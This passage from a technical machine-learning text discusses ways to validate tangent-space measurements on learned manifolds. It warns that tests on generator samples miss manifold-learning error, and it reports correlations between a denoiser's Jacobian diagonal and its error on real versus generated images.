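The last check uses data sampled from the generator, as in the generative design of Bordt and colleagues. The tangent spaces then have no error from learning the manifold, so a wrong result suggests a fault in the procedure, such as an unnormalised projector, a failed search for the latent code or an unsuitable cutoff for small singular values.

One way to check a measurement is to replace the classifier with a function whose tangent fraction is known. The squared distance to the decoder's surface has a normal gradient at a nearby point, so the tangent fraction should be zero. The first latent coordinate of the nearest point on the surface has a tangent gradient, so the fraction should be one.

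Passing this check validates only the arithmetic. The test data are sampled from the generator, so the learned manifold is the true one by construction. With photographs, the mismatch between the learned manifold and the real one is the most important error, and this check can't detect it. A decoder with tilted tangents, bridges between classes or a collapsed dimension would pass as easily as a perfect one.

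Ribas and Oliveras Tous found a case where this changes the conclusion. For an ideal denoiser, σ² times the Jacobian's diagonal equals the expected squared denoising error at each pixel, so the diagonal should be larger where the error is. They computed the rank correlation between the diagonal and the actual error on three sets of images, two of them real.

| Images | ImageNet model | CIFAR-10 model |
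|---|---|---|
| Photographs from another collection (COCO) | −0.132 | −0.091 |
| Photographs like the training data | −0.131 | −0.077 |
| The model's own samples | +0.058 | +0.029 |

On real photographs, the diagonal's ranking of the pixels had a weak negative correlation with the correct ranking, even for images like those in the training data. On the models' own samples the correlation was positive, so testing only on those samples would not have revealed the reversal.

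Datasets with a known manifold, such as FONTS, Squiggles or the dSprites grid, allow a stricter test. One trains a generative model on their images and measures the angles between its tangent spaces and the exact ones. This test includes the error from learning the manifold, which tests on generated data leave out, but the images are much simpler than photographs.
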